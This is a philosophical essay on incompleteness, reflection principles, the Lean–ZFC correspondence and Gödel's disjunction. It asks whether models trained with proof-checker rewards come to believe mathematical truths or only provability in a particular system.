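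We can settle some disagreements between S and T if we know only that both are consistent. Suppose S proves a Π1 sentence φ and T refutes it. If φ were false, S could also refute it by checking a counterexample, and would be inconsistent. So φ is true, and T has proved a falsehood. For example, Lean proves Con(ZFC), and ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) refutes it. If both systems are consistent, the second is wrong, and we can conclude this without assuming that Lean is sound.

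The twin prime conjecture has a more complicated form, so it could be false even if a consistent system S proves it. If S is also Σ1-sound, its proof does guarantee that the conjecture is true, because each case of the conjecture is a Σ1 sentence. If S is merely consistent and another system disproves the conjecture, either system could have proved something false.

Traffic law is different in this respect. The British and French rules are each consistent, but we could never conclude from that alone that one of them is wrong about which side to drive on.

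### Lean and ZFC∞ on second-order arithmetic

The argument about sound systems assumes soundness, which a sceptic might question. Bresolin and Mamino prove, without assuming soundness, that Lean and ZFC∞ have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic. Sentences of second-order arithmetic can describe most of the sets of real numbers that mathematicians use every day, but they can't quantify over all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

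Each sentence has a conventional translation into both systems:

| Second-order arithmetic | In set theory | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| number | finite ordinal (the set of smaller numbers) | member of `Nat` |
| set of numbers | set of finite ordinals | member of `Set Nat` |

The theorem is that ZFC∞ proves the set-theoretic version of a sentence φ if and only if Lean proves the Lean version.

Suppose first that ZFC∞ proves φ. The proof uses only finitely many axioms about inaccessible cardinals, so Lean has enough universes to build Benjamin Werner's model of the axioms used, in which sets are trees. Lean can then prove that φ holds in the model, but there φ is about trees that represent finite ordinals, not about `Nat`. Bresolin and Mamino therefore pair every member of `Nat` with the tree for the same number, and every member of `Set Nat` with the tree for the same set. They show that every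 tree for a number or a set of numbers is paired in this way, and that the pairing preserves addition, multiplication and membership. By induction on formulas, they conclude that φ holds in the model exactly when it holds of `Nat`. They have checked this half in Lean.

Now suppose that Lean proves φ. Mario Carneiro's interpretation turns every Lean statement into a set with at most one member, and every proof of the statement into a member of that set. ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals therefore proves that the set for φ isn't empty. Carneiro's interpretation covers only a few basic kinds of type directly, so Bresolin and Mamino first replace `Nat` with an equivalent type of trees. They then show that the interpretation turns this type into a countable set that matches the finite ordinals, again with addition and multiplication preserved. The set for φ therefore has a member exactly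 when φ holds of the finite ordinals, so ZFC∞ proves φ.

Rute and Olšák (2025) had sketched the same argument in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, posted on 31 December. James Hanson then pointed out that it extends well beyond arithmetic, to any structure that ZFC can define and prove unique up to exactly one relabelling, such as the real numbers. Lean and set theory may construct such a structure differently, but the results match. Hanson made an exception for statements that mention Lean's choice function, which picks a member from every nonempty type. Lean's axioms don't determine which member it picks, so there is no particular function in set theory to compare it with.

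### Equal consistency and the choice of translation

Werner and Carneiro's earlier result is that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC∞ is, which means that either both systems prove 0 = 1 or neither does. Equiconsistent systems can prove different theorems. For example, ZFC and ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, but if ZFC is Σ1-sound, only the second proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

Bresolin and Mamino's theorem also depends on the translation, because the two systems have different languages. Lean can build a model of ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC), whose finite ordinals include elements that don't correspond to any of Lean's natural numbers. If we translated "number" into Lean as "finite ordinal in that model", Lean would prove the translation of ¬Con(ZFC). ZFC∞ proves Con(ZFC), so the two systems would appear to contradict each other.

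A bad translation can also produce meaningless agreement between two systems. In 1967 Marian Pour-El and Saul Kripke showed that, if PA and ZFC are consistent, a computer can pair off all the sentences of PA with all the sentences of ZFC in a way that matches theorems with theorems and preserves logical words such as "not" and "and". ZFC proves far more arithmetic than PA, so the pairing can't preserve what the sentences mean about numbers.

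Bresolin and Mamino avoid both problems by using the translations that users of these systems already take for granted. Half of their proof would have been easier if they had translated "number" as a finite ordinal in Werner's model, but no Lean user means that by "number".

### New Foundations

Lean can also help show that a system is consistent even though it contradicts Lean about sets. W. V. Quine's *New Foundations* (NF), proposed in 1937, has a set of all sets, which ZFC rules out. To avoid paradoxes, NF lets a formula define a set only if we can number its variables so that y's number is one higher than x's wherever the formula contains "x is a member of y", and the two numbers are the same wherever it contains "x equals y". "x is not a member of x" fails this test because x would need a number one higher than its own. Ernst Specker proved that NF refutes the axiom of choice, as *On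 the consistency of NF via Fuzzy Forcing* (2025) mentions. Choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

For decades, nobody knew whether NF was consistent. Randall Holmes had claimed a proof since 2010, and *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw, 2024) describes a complete Lean version. According to the project page, also titled *New Foundations is consistent* (Con(NF)), Lean checks the hard part, a model of a related theory called tangled type theory. In that theory, sets have levels, and a set's members at any one lower level determine the whole set. The project cites, but did not check in Lean, an older theorem that NF is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is. In a discussion with Rute (2025), Lean users estimated from the universes in the Lean proof that the proof needs about 11 inaccessible cardinals, far more than Holmes thinks necessary.

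A model trained with a checker for NF could earn a reward for refuting the axiom of choice, and a model trained with Lean could earn one for using it. NF has a set of everything and ZFC can't, so it is reasonable to say that the two theories describe different kinds of set. That wouldn't explain a disagreement about a Π1 sentence of arithmetic. NF is consistent, so every Π1 sentence it proves is true, and Lean could refute one only if it were inconsistent. NF might still prove a false Σ1 sentence, since consistency alone doesn't rule that out.

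### Is content relative to the checker?

Nearly all of the BB(5) proof now exists in both Rocq and Lean. *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?* (2026) describes two ways to move such proofs between proof assistants. A program can convert the steps that one kernel checks into steps for another, or a language model can rewrite the human-readable proof. Krauss and Schropp, in *A Mechanized Translation from Higher-Order Logic to Set Theory*, built a converter from Isabelle/HOL to Isabelle/ZF. It turns types into non-empty sets and adds explicit proofs that each object belongs to the right set, and Isabelle then rechecks the result. With such a converter, a model could earn rewards from two checkers for the same reasoning.

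If content is relative to the checker, each of these translations changes which system a statement is about. A defender of the provability reading can accept this and reply that the two systems are closely related. By Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, Lean and ZFC∞ prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic. If two models trained with checkers for these systems gave the same verdict on such a sentence, they would both be right or both be wrong, whichever system their states were about.

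The reply doesn't work for systems that differ in what they can prove. Suppose a model trained with Isabelle/HOL and a model trained with Lean both accept Con(ZFC), and both therefore expect Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, to run forever. If ZFC is consistent, it does. On the provability reading, the Lean model is right about Con(ZFC) and the Isabelle model is wrong, although they make the same correct prediction for the same reason. On the truth reading, both are right, and the only difference is that the Lean model could have earned a reward for proving Con(ZFC).

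A shared subject matter would also explain why the systems agree. Both halves of Bresolin and Mamino's proof match the numbers of one system with the numbers of the other, and the agreement about theorems follows from that match. The match is good evidence that a Lean model and a set-theory model refer to the same numbers. However, it would still hold if both systems described the same nonstandard numbers, so it won't convince someone who doubts that either model refers to the ordinary ones.

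Under Rudolf Carnap's principle of tolerance, people may adopt any rules they state clearly. This principle suits many of the differences between proof assistants. It would be odd to ask whether Lean or Cubical Agda is correct about equality, or what 1/0 really is. Univalence helps mathematicians who want to treat equivalent structures as the same, while Lean's rule saves others from tracking which proof of an equation they used. Avigad says that the best foundation depends on what one wants to do with it, and that some preferences are a matter of taste. Tolerance also lets people study NF without first deciding whether the axiom of choice is true.

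Carnap would let us adopt ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) too. But anyone who adopted it and kept using "number" in the ordinary way would expect Reshetnikov's machine to halt. If ZFC is consistent, the machine will never halt, whichever rules we adopt.

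## Adding axioms: consistency statements and reflection principles

Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, although ZFC cannot prove this if it is true. They can add the statement that ZFC is consistent, Con(ZFC), as an axiom, then add the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. A checker for one fixed system never adds such axioms. One explanation is that the mathematicians understand what it means for ZFC's theorems to be true, while the checker only applies rules. To judge this explanation, we need to know what each new axiom adds and why people add it.

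### From consistency to reflection

A *reflection principle* for a system T is an axiom, or a family of axioms, stating that what T proves is true. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, compares three kinds with the weaker statement that T is consistent:

| Added to T | What it means |
|---|---|
| Con(T) | T does not prove 0 = 1 |
| Local reflection | for each sentence φ, an axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" |
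| Uniform reflection | for each formula φ(x), an axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" |
| Global reflection | a single axiom, "every sentence that T proves is true" |

Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom lets us prove T's Gödel sentence and that the machine searching for a contradiction in T never halts. It also lets us prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", because the conjecture is a Π1 sentence and a consistent system that contains basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence. By Löb's theorem, T alone can prove that conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself.

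Local reflection includes Con(T), because one of its axioms is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It also proves that T plus Con(T) is consistent:

```
1.  Prov(¬Con(T)) → ¬Con(T)     local reflection
2.  Con(T)                      local reflection for 0 = 1
3.  ¬Prov(¬Con(T))              from 1 and 2
```

Line 3 means that T does not refute Con(T), so adding Con(T) to T produces no contradiction. We can repeat the argument any finite number of times to show that each new system is consistent too.

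Goodstein's theorem shows what uniform reflection adds. PA can prove that, for every starting number, there is a PA proof that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0, but it cannot prove that all the sequences reach 0. Uniform reflection for PA allows the step from "PA proves every case" to "every case holds". Halbach describes it as a formal version of the ω-rule, Carnap's rule with infinitely many premises.

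Global reflection requires a truth predicate, which arithmetic cannot define for its own sentences. Lean can define one for arithmetic sentences, so a single Lean sentence can state that every arithmetic sentence provable in Lean is true.

Adding Con(T) to a consistent theory T can produce a contradiction. For example, ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency statement makes it inconsistent. Someone who adds Con(ZFC) because they think the axioms of ZFC are true doesn't have the same reason to add a consistency statement to this system, but someone who adds one to every system will get a contradiction here at the first step.

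### Turing's progressions

Alan Turing studied repeated additions of this kind in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. Let T₀ be T, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the statement that Tₙ is consistent. T_ω combines all these systems, and T_ω+1 adds the statement that T_ω is consistent. Turing asked whether every true Π1 sentence has a proof at some stage.

The answer is yes, but Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, warns his readers that it is disappointing. T_ω has infinitely many new axioms, so we need a program to list them, and what the next stage proves depends on which program we choose. Here is a program designed for Goldbach's conjecture:

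```
list the axioms of T
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    if no even number from 4 to t is a counterexample:
        add Con(T_t)
    otherwise:
        add Con(S), where S is the system this program lists
```

The program can refer to its own output by a trick similar to the diagonal lemma. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program eventually adds Con(S) to S. S then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. So if S is consistent, the conjecture is true. The next stage, S plus Con(S), therefore proves the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the last line of the program never runs, and S is T_ω. The same method works for any other true Π1 sentence.

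The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the consistency statements for T₀, T₁ and so on contribute nothing to this proof. A simpler program could list the axioms of T and add 0 = 1 if it ever found a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, this program lists exactly the axioms of T, and the statement that the listed system is consistent implies the conjecture. But nobody can tell that the program lists only the axioms of T without knowing that the conjecture is true.

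### Feferman's theorem

Turing hoped that local reflection would also reach more complicated truths, such as the twin prime conjecture if it is true. It can't reach all of them, because everything provable in such a progression already follows from T and the true Π1 sentences. Local reflection adds axioms of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". If T doesn't prove φ, then "T does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence and implies the axiom. If T does prove φ, then T also proves the axiom. The same reasoning applies at every later stage. Goodstein's theorem doesn't follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences, so no such progression starting from PA proves it.

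Iterating uniform reflection proves much more. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that for every true arithmetic sentence φ, some such progression starting from PA proves φ. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give a simpler proof in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. They use φ to construct a computable ordering in which every descending sequence is finite if and only if φ is true. They then add uniform reflection repeatedly along this ordering. The resulting system can carry out induction along the ordering, which lets it prove φ. If the twin prime conjecture is true, a progression of length ω + 1 is enough to prove it.

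The difficulty is the same as in Turing's result. We have reason to trust the stages only if every descent in the ordering ends, which happens only if φ is true. A program can construct the ordering from φ, but it does so for false sentences too, so we can't learn from its output whether every descent ends. No single progression of this kind can prove every arithmetic truth either, because a program can list its theorems, and Gödel's theorem implies that no consistent system with this property proves every true Π1 sentence. Feferman showed that some infinite paths through the possible stages prove all arithmetic truths, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetic truths themselves.

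We could avoid the circularity by using an ordering only after an earlier stage has proved that all descents in that ordering end. Halbach discusses progressions with a restriction of this kind. But a computer can follow this rule, so a program can list everything provable under it. If that collection is consistent, it too leaves out some truths.

### Does accepting a system commit us to its soundness?

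The philosopher Walter Dean gave the name *implicit commitment thesis* to the claim that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not prove. The usual example is the statement that the theory is consistent. Halbach wrote in an earlier book that many logicians find it "at least as odd if not incoherent" to accept a theory without believing that it is consistent.

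Brauer (2022) argues for local reflection in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*. Suppose we have no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms of T. A reason to doubt "if T proves φ, then φ" would require a plausible scenario in which T proves φ but φ fails. Since φ follows from the axioms, at least one axiom would also fail in that scenario. But we have no reason to doubt any axiom, so we have no reason to doubt the reflection principle either. Brauer requires that we recognise the description of T as describing axioms we accept, which excludes Turing's program for anyone unsure about Goldbach's conjecture.

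*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, 2023) derives uniform reflection from two principles that look weaker. The first implies that our commitments stay the same if we rewrite the axioms of a theory T without changing what it proves, provided that a simple procedure converts the proofs. The second is that if elementary reasoning shows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms, we are committed to "for every n, φ(n)". For each number d, T already proves "if d codes a derivation of φ, then φ", so we can add all these sentences as axioms without changing our commitments. By the second principle, we are then committed to "for every d, if d codes a derivation of φ, then φ", which is reflection for φ. The same argument works when φ is about an arbitrary number, which gives uniform reflection. However, the second principle resembles the ω-rule, so anyone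 who doubts uniform reflection has grounds to doubt that principle too.

Dean objects that some views of mathematics give a reason to accept one system and nothing stronger. He calls such a system "epistemically stable". One example comes from the philosopher William Tait, whose finitist accepts only reasoning about finite sequences, without PA's full principle of induction. For a weak system that the finitist accepts, uniform reflection is equivalent to full induction. If accepting the weak system carried a commitment to uniform reflection, the finitist would be committed to all of PA. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the numbers alone. On this view, recognising that PA's Gödel sentence is true also requires thinking about proofs.

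Brauer replies that Tait's finitist can accept each axiom separately but cannot grasp them all as one system, so the argument for local reflection doesn't apply. Brauer grants that a creature could accept PA without a general concept of proof, but points out that people can acquire one. Nicolai and Mario Piazza, in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, divide the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts a system is committed to a fixed "semantic core", such as the claim that its axioms are true. This core need not prove anything new about numbers. Any further commitment depends on why they accept the system. This explains why Feferman could go beyond PA while Isaacson had a reason to stop there.

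Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". In his view, people add a theory of truth, use it to sketch a proof that the system is sound, and then forget that they added it. He also describes a reasonable-looking theory of truth that proves only true arithmetic sentences after any finite number of reflection steps but becomes inconsistent at stage ω + 1.

If Halbach is right, going beyond a system depends on a concept of truth. But a fixed checker can use such a concept for weaker systems. In Lean, one can define arithmetical truth and use it to prove that PA is sound, and a model can earn a reward for that proof. The model could then apply the same reasoning to Lean's own axioms and conclude that Lean is consistent, but Lean would never accept that conclusion as a theorem.

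### Dummett on meaning and use

Michael Dummett's 1963 essay on Gödel's theorem starts from the idea that to understand a word is to know how to use it. He thought that for any correct system of arithmetic, we can recognise that some sentence is true even though the system cannot prove it. So no formal system fully describes how we use "natural number", and our understanding of the term seems to go beyond any description of its use.

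Dummett answered that we can learn a concept through use even though no exact rule covers all its applications. *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"* (Wright, 1994) explains that Dummett considered the concept of a ground for asserting something of all natural numbers to be *indefinitely extensible*, meaning that any exact description of such grounds gives us a new ground that it left out. For example, if we accept that everything PA proves is true, we have a ground for asserting Con(PA). Dummett regarded this as a kind of vagueness, so our understanding of the concept need not have already contained every later extension.

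Gödel's argument assumes that T is consistent. Dummett argued that T is consistent because its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. He admitted that this proof is hardly "genuinely informative", because anyone who doubts that T is consistent will also doubt that all its axioms are true. Gheorghiu reports Wright's concern that people may be mistaking the discovery that they are committed to the Gödel sentence for a proof of it.

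Moore (1998), in *More on "the philosophical significance of Gödel's theorem"*, thinks the problem was never that serious, because the idea that meaning is use doesn't require us to capture all the truths of arithmetic. Wrigley, in *Is the concept natural number vague?*, argues from Feferman's theorem that the grounds for asserting something of all numbers are not indefinitely extensible. But Dummett cared about grounds that people can recognise, and Feferman's theorem doesn't tell us how to recognise the right progression.

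Both sides distinguish what one system proves from what mathematicians can prove by any legitimate means. A sentence is *absolutely provable* if a mathematician could come to recognise some argument as a correct proof of it. Con(PA) is absolutely provable but not provable in PA. Brauer's argument implies that we could never be mathematically certain that an ordinary list of axioms proves everything we can be mathematically certain of. If we were, we could also be certain that the list is consistent, which the list doesn't prove.

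Someone replacing truth with provability could therefore choose absolute provability, which avoids the objection based on any one system's Gödel sentence. But this doesn't support the claim that checker rewards fix the meaning "provable in Lean". A sentence that is absolutely provable but not provable in Lean earns no reward, so rewards from Lean reflect absolute provability no better than they reflect truth.

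### Adding Con(Lean) to the checker

Suppose trainers add Con(Lean) to the axioms that the checker permits. A sentence φ then becomes newly provable exactly when Lean proves "if Lean is consistent, then φ" but does not prove φ. If the enlarged system is consistent, the table shows which proofs could properly earn a reward:

| Statement | Lean | Lean with Con(Lean) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean is consistent | no | yes |
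| Lean's Gödel sentence | no | yes |
| Lean cannot settle the continuum hypothesis | no | yes |
| If Lean proves Goldbach's conjecture, it is true | only if Lean proves the conjecture | yes |
| House's 493-state machine never halts | no | no |
| Lean with Con(Lean) is consistent | no | no |

Adding Con(Lean) as an axiom only lets a model drop the hypothesis "if Lean is consistent" from theorems it could already be rewarded for proving with that hypothesis. Con(Lean) itself now has a one-line proof, and the reward for it reflects the trainers' confidence in Lean rather than any discovery by the model.

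The axiom can also make some theorems that Lean already proves without it much easier to prove. An example is Lean's version of Saitou and Noguchi's sentence, which says that it has no derivation in Lean below a given length. If that limit is large enough, no computer could check a derivation of the sentence in Lean. With Con(Lean) as an axiom, the sentence has a short proof, because a derivation below the limit would make Lean inconsistent.

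The last row of the table follows from the second incompleteness theorem, applied to the enlarged system. A new machine can search for contradictions in that system. The statement that this machine never halts is a new true Π1 sentence, and no model can earn a reward for proving it. If the trainers add this sentence too, the larger system will have another such sentence. They could write a program that keeps adding consistency statements forever, but Gödel's theorem would also apply to the system containing all of them.

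On the provability reading, adding an axiom also changes the content of the model's states, because "provable in this system" now refers to a different system. Even the content of its belief that 7 × 8 = 56 would change, although the model multiplies as before.

### Rewarding the choice of axioms

The trainers cannot use Lean to decide whether to add Con(Lean) or ¬Con(Lean) as an axiom. If Lean is Σ1-sound, adding either one leaves it consistent, so waiting for a contradiction would never rule out ¬Con(Lean), the false one. Running the machine that searches for contradictions in Lean would not rule it out either, because ¬Con(Lean) implies only that the machine halts eventually, not that it halts by any particular time.

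Gödel argued in a 1947 essay on the continuum problem that mathematicians could accept an axiom because of its consequences, even if it is not obvious. Such an axiom might solve many open problems, or give much shorter proofs of results that can be proved without it. Brauer notes that philosophers now widely accept such reasons, and cites two 1988 papers by Penelope Maddy, *Believing the Axioms*, as a classic study of their role in set theory.

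A training program could measure part of this by rewarding a model for proposing an axiom that shortens proofs of theorems Lean can prove without it. But false axioms can score well on this test. Given ¬Con(Lean) as an axiom, a model can prove "¬Con(Lean) or χ" in one line for any sentence χ, and some sentences of this form are theorems of Lean whose shortest ordinary proofs are enormously long. The same is true of Con(Lean) and "Con(Lean) or χ", so shorter proofs alone do not favour the true axiom.

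Mathematicians would dismiss these theorems as contrived, because they want axioms that help with questions they already care about and that fit what they believe about numbers and sets. Trainers could ask people to judge proposed axioms by those criteria, or train another model to imitate their judgements. Rewards based on these judgements could favour Con(Lean) over its negation, but they would depend on what the judges find convincing, and Lean could not check whether the judges were right.

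## Gödel's disjunction and whether humans and machines are on a par

According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), Gödel took people's ability to come up with new axioms as a sign that the human mind is more than a machine. But he knew that his theorems don't prove this. In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture he drew a weaker conclusion, now called *Gödel's disjunction*: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are arithmetic problems that no human could ever settle by proof. Whether people have limits similar to a checker's matters to any argument that those limits restrict what a model can mean.

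### Deriving the disjunction

Let K be the set of arithmetic sentences that are absolutely provable, meaning provable by any legitimate means and not just in one system. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, derives the disjunction in essentially these steps:

```
1.  Every sentence in K is true.
2.  K includes basic arithmetic and whatever follows from its members.
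3.  Suppose a machine can list exactly the sentences in K.
4.  Then some true sentence φ is not in K.    first incompleteness theorem
5.  ¬φ is not in K either.                    from 1, since ¬φ is false
```

So either no machine can list K, or some arithmetic truth is *absolutely undecidable*, meaning that nobody could ever prove or refute it. Gödel pointed out that both could be true.

The derivation doesn't quite support the word "surpasses". A set that no machine can list may still be part of a set that a machine can list. For example, a machine can list all arithmetic sentences, but no machine can list only the true ones. So even if no machine could list exactly what people can prove, some machine might prove all of it and more.

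Gödel believed the first half is true and the second false. He also thought each half would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it is more than the brain, which seems to be a machine with finitely many parts. If some problems are absolutely undecidable, mathematics is not just something we made up, because a creator knows everything about its creations. The second inference is weak, because people invented the instructions for the machine Antihydra and still don't know whether it halts.

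### Whose mind is this?

The derivation is about an idealised mathematician, who differs from real ones in several ways:

- The mathematician has unlimited time and memory, and knows every truth of logic. Most of these, Koellner notes, have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.
- The mathematician never accepts a false sentence.
- It is always definite whether such a mathematician could prove a given sentence, and whether the sentence is true.

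Without the first idealisation the question is trivial. In his 1967 essay *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Benacerraf (2003) points out that any actual person proves only finitely many things, and a machine can print any finite list.

Koellner accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument, because they favour people who think the mind surpasses machines, but he doubts that the debate makes sense in these terms. Even the first half of the disjunction has several versions. Avron (2020) lists some, including the claims that the mind doesn't reduce to the brain and that no machine can simulate the mind's work in arithmetic, and finds that no two are really equivalent.

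### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem establishes the first half. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. Any machine that proves arithmetic sentences corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, the machine cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. We can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

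Lucas compares his argument to a game. An opponent describes a machine that is supposed to match the mind, and Lucas replies with that machine's Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds that sentence as an axiom, or writes a program that keeps adding such sentences, Lucas just has a new machine to beat. Alan Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way. Lucas answers that his opponent needs a single machine that matches the mind, so Lucas only has to show that each one fails.

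The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The main objection to both versions is that the third premise needs more than Gödel's theorem provides. The theorem shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent.

Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. Because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, this system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether it was. We now know that the system is consistent, but only because Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Nobody could have seen this just by following Gödel's argument. The same problem arises when any other Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is added to PA. Somebody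 who could always tell whether a system is consistent would know every Π1 truth. No machine can do that, so assuming that people can assumes what Lucas wants to prove.

Lucas anticipated this objection and replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, as a machine sometimes malfunctions, and correct a contradiction when they notice one. He added that we must assume we are consistent if we are to think at all. He concluded that if a machine matches the mind, it is consistent too. But this reply establishes only that G is true if the machine matches the mind. Lucas could still be unable to prove G, because he might not know whether the machine matches his mind.

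### Benacerraf's reply

Benacerraf first asks what Lucas can do that a machine cannot. Suppose a machine called Maud proves theorems by fixed rules. If she is consistent, she cannot derive her Gödel sentence by those rules, but neither can Lucas. He can only argue for it informally, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Maud from doing the same, as long as she doesn't count the informal argument as one of her formal proofs.

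He then rebuilds Lucas's argument more carefully. Let W be a machine, and suppose that:

- Lucas can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that he himself can prove everything W proves.
- W proves everything Lucas can prove.

Lucas knows that whatever he can prove is true. By the second assumption, he can therefore prove that W is consistent. By the third, W can prove this as well. But then, by the second incompleteness theorem, W is inconsistent, and Lucas can prove a contradiction too. So the three assumptions cannot all hold.

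Lucas would reject the third assumption, which says that a machine can match him. Benacerraf observes that Lucas could just as well reject the second. He might be a machine whose program is too complicated for him to work out. Even if someone gave him the full program, he could not prove both that it is adequate for arithmetic and that he can prove everything it proves.

### Knowing that one is a machine

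The logician William Reinhardt made this possibility precise. He worked with arithmetic plus an operator for "it is absolutely provable that", which obeys the same laws as Gödel's provability operator of 1933. Koellner uses a version called EAT, which also includes Tarski's rules for truth. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, so Gödel had some justification for calling it a "mathematically established fact". The table shows three claims that an idealised mathematician might make, and whether EAT allows them:

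| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what I can prove | yes (Reinhardt) |
| I can prove that some machine does this | yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that I can prove does this | no (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one of a thousand raffle tickets will win without knowing which one. Similarly, a mathematician could know that they are a machine without knowing which machine they are. A review of Carlson's *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2001) words the excluded claim as "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one".

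These results show that nobody can prove the first half of Gödel's disjunction from the principles in EAT, but they don't show that anyone is a machine. Koellner thinks those principles cover everything Lucas and Penrose assumed in their early arguments.

Penrose gave a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose I am the machine F. I know that what I can prove is true, so F is sound. Adding "I am F" to F then gives another sound system, F′, so I can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ proves everything I can conclude from the supposition that I am F, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

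This argument needs no separate proof that F is consistent, so it avoids the objection to Lucas, but its use of the word "true" creates another problem. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, points out that Penrose seems to apply "true" and "knowable" without restriction, even to sentences that contain those words. The sentence "This sentence is not true" then leads to a contradiction, whether or not minds are machines. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that the argument cannot be formalized in a straightforward way in any consistent theory.

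Gödel hoped that a solution to these paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this with DTK, a system in which "true" can apply to sentences that contain the word "true". DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half of it, and Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Koellner also gives reasons to expect the same result from other plausible theories of truth.

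Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, think DTK shows a little more. In that system, if a machine matches people exactly on arithmetic, there is some other statement that people can know and the machine cannot prove. They stress that this difference doesn't make the mind superior, since a machine might also prove arithmetic sentences that people cannot know. In that case, they add, people could never know that the machine is consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths, and ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) is a counterexample if ZFC is consistent. But the argument works if we replace "consistent" with "sound". If people could prove that everything the machine proves is true, they could also prove each of its theorems by running the machine until the theorem appeared.

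The AI proofs of 2026 are not examples of this. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's standard axioms, so a mathematician with unlimited time could check every line. The proof shows that AI can help find proofs that people alone had failed to find, but it is not evidence for either half of the disjunction.

### People learn from accepted proofs too

A student gets marks when a teacher accepts a proof, and a researcher gets a publication when referees do. Most mathematicians have no other way to find out whether they are right about, say, inaccessible cardinals. This suggests an argument from parity:

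1. Human mathematicians learn much of their mathematics from rewards for accepted proofs.
2. Their beliefs are nevertheless about numbers and sets, not about which proofs people accept.
3. So learning from such rewards doesn't by itself restrict a learner to beliefs about accepted proofs.

A deductivist would reject the second premise but would still agree that models and people are on a par.

Teachers and referees don't follow the rules of one formal system. They might accept a good argument for Con(Lean), which Lean's kernel would never accept if Lean is consistent. Someone could cite this difference as a reason to treat models differently from people. But the four-premise argument about checker rewards identified the content of a state with whatever condition explains the reward. Applied to people, it would make that content "acceptable to mathematicians" or, after some idealisation, "absolutely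 provable".

Whether "absolutely provable" differs from "true" depends on the second half of Gödel's disjunction, which says that some arithmetic truths are absolutely undecidable. If it holds, even ideal referees would never accept proofs of those truths, and people would be in the same position as a model trained with Lean, except that people could prove more. If it is false, every arithmetic truth is absolutely provable, and the first half must hold. Anyone who wants to use Gödel's theorem to limit models but not people therefore needs the second half to be false, and Koellner's results suggest that nobody is close to proving that it is.

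Even a proof would help only idealised mathematicians. Actual referees have limited time and sometimes accept incorrect proofs. If rewards determine meaning, these facts should affect what mathematicians mean, but hardly anyone thinks a belief in Fermat's Last Theorem is about the habits of referees.

### Counting, understanding and new axioms

Those who think humans and machines differ might point to parts of human learning that a proof checker doesn't supply, such as counting and measuring. A child who puts seven coins next to five coins and counts twelve has tested 7 + 5 = 12 without any proof. A model that had learned only from Lean would lack this kind of experience.

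But counting confirms only particular facts about fairly small numbers, so it cannot confirm that there are infinitely many primes. If people can mean something by "every number" that goes beyond what they have counted, they must be able to extend what they learned from small cases. A model could in principle do the same with worked calculations or the results of running programs. Nobody counts or measures inaccessible cardinals, so counting and measuring cannot explain how people have beliefs about them.

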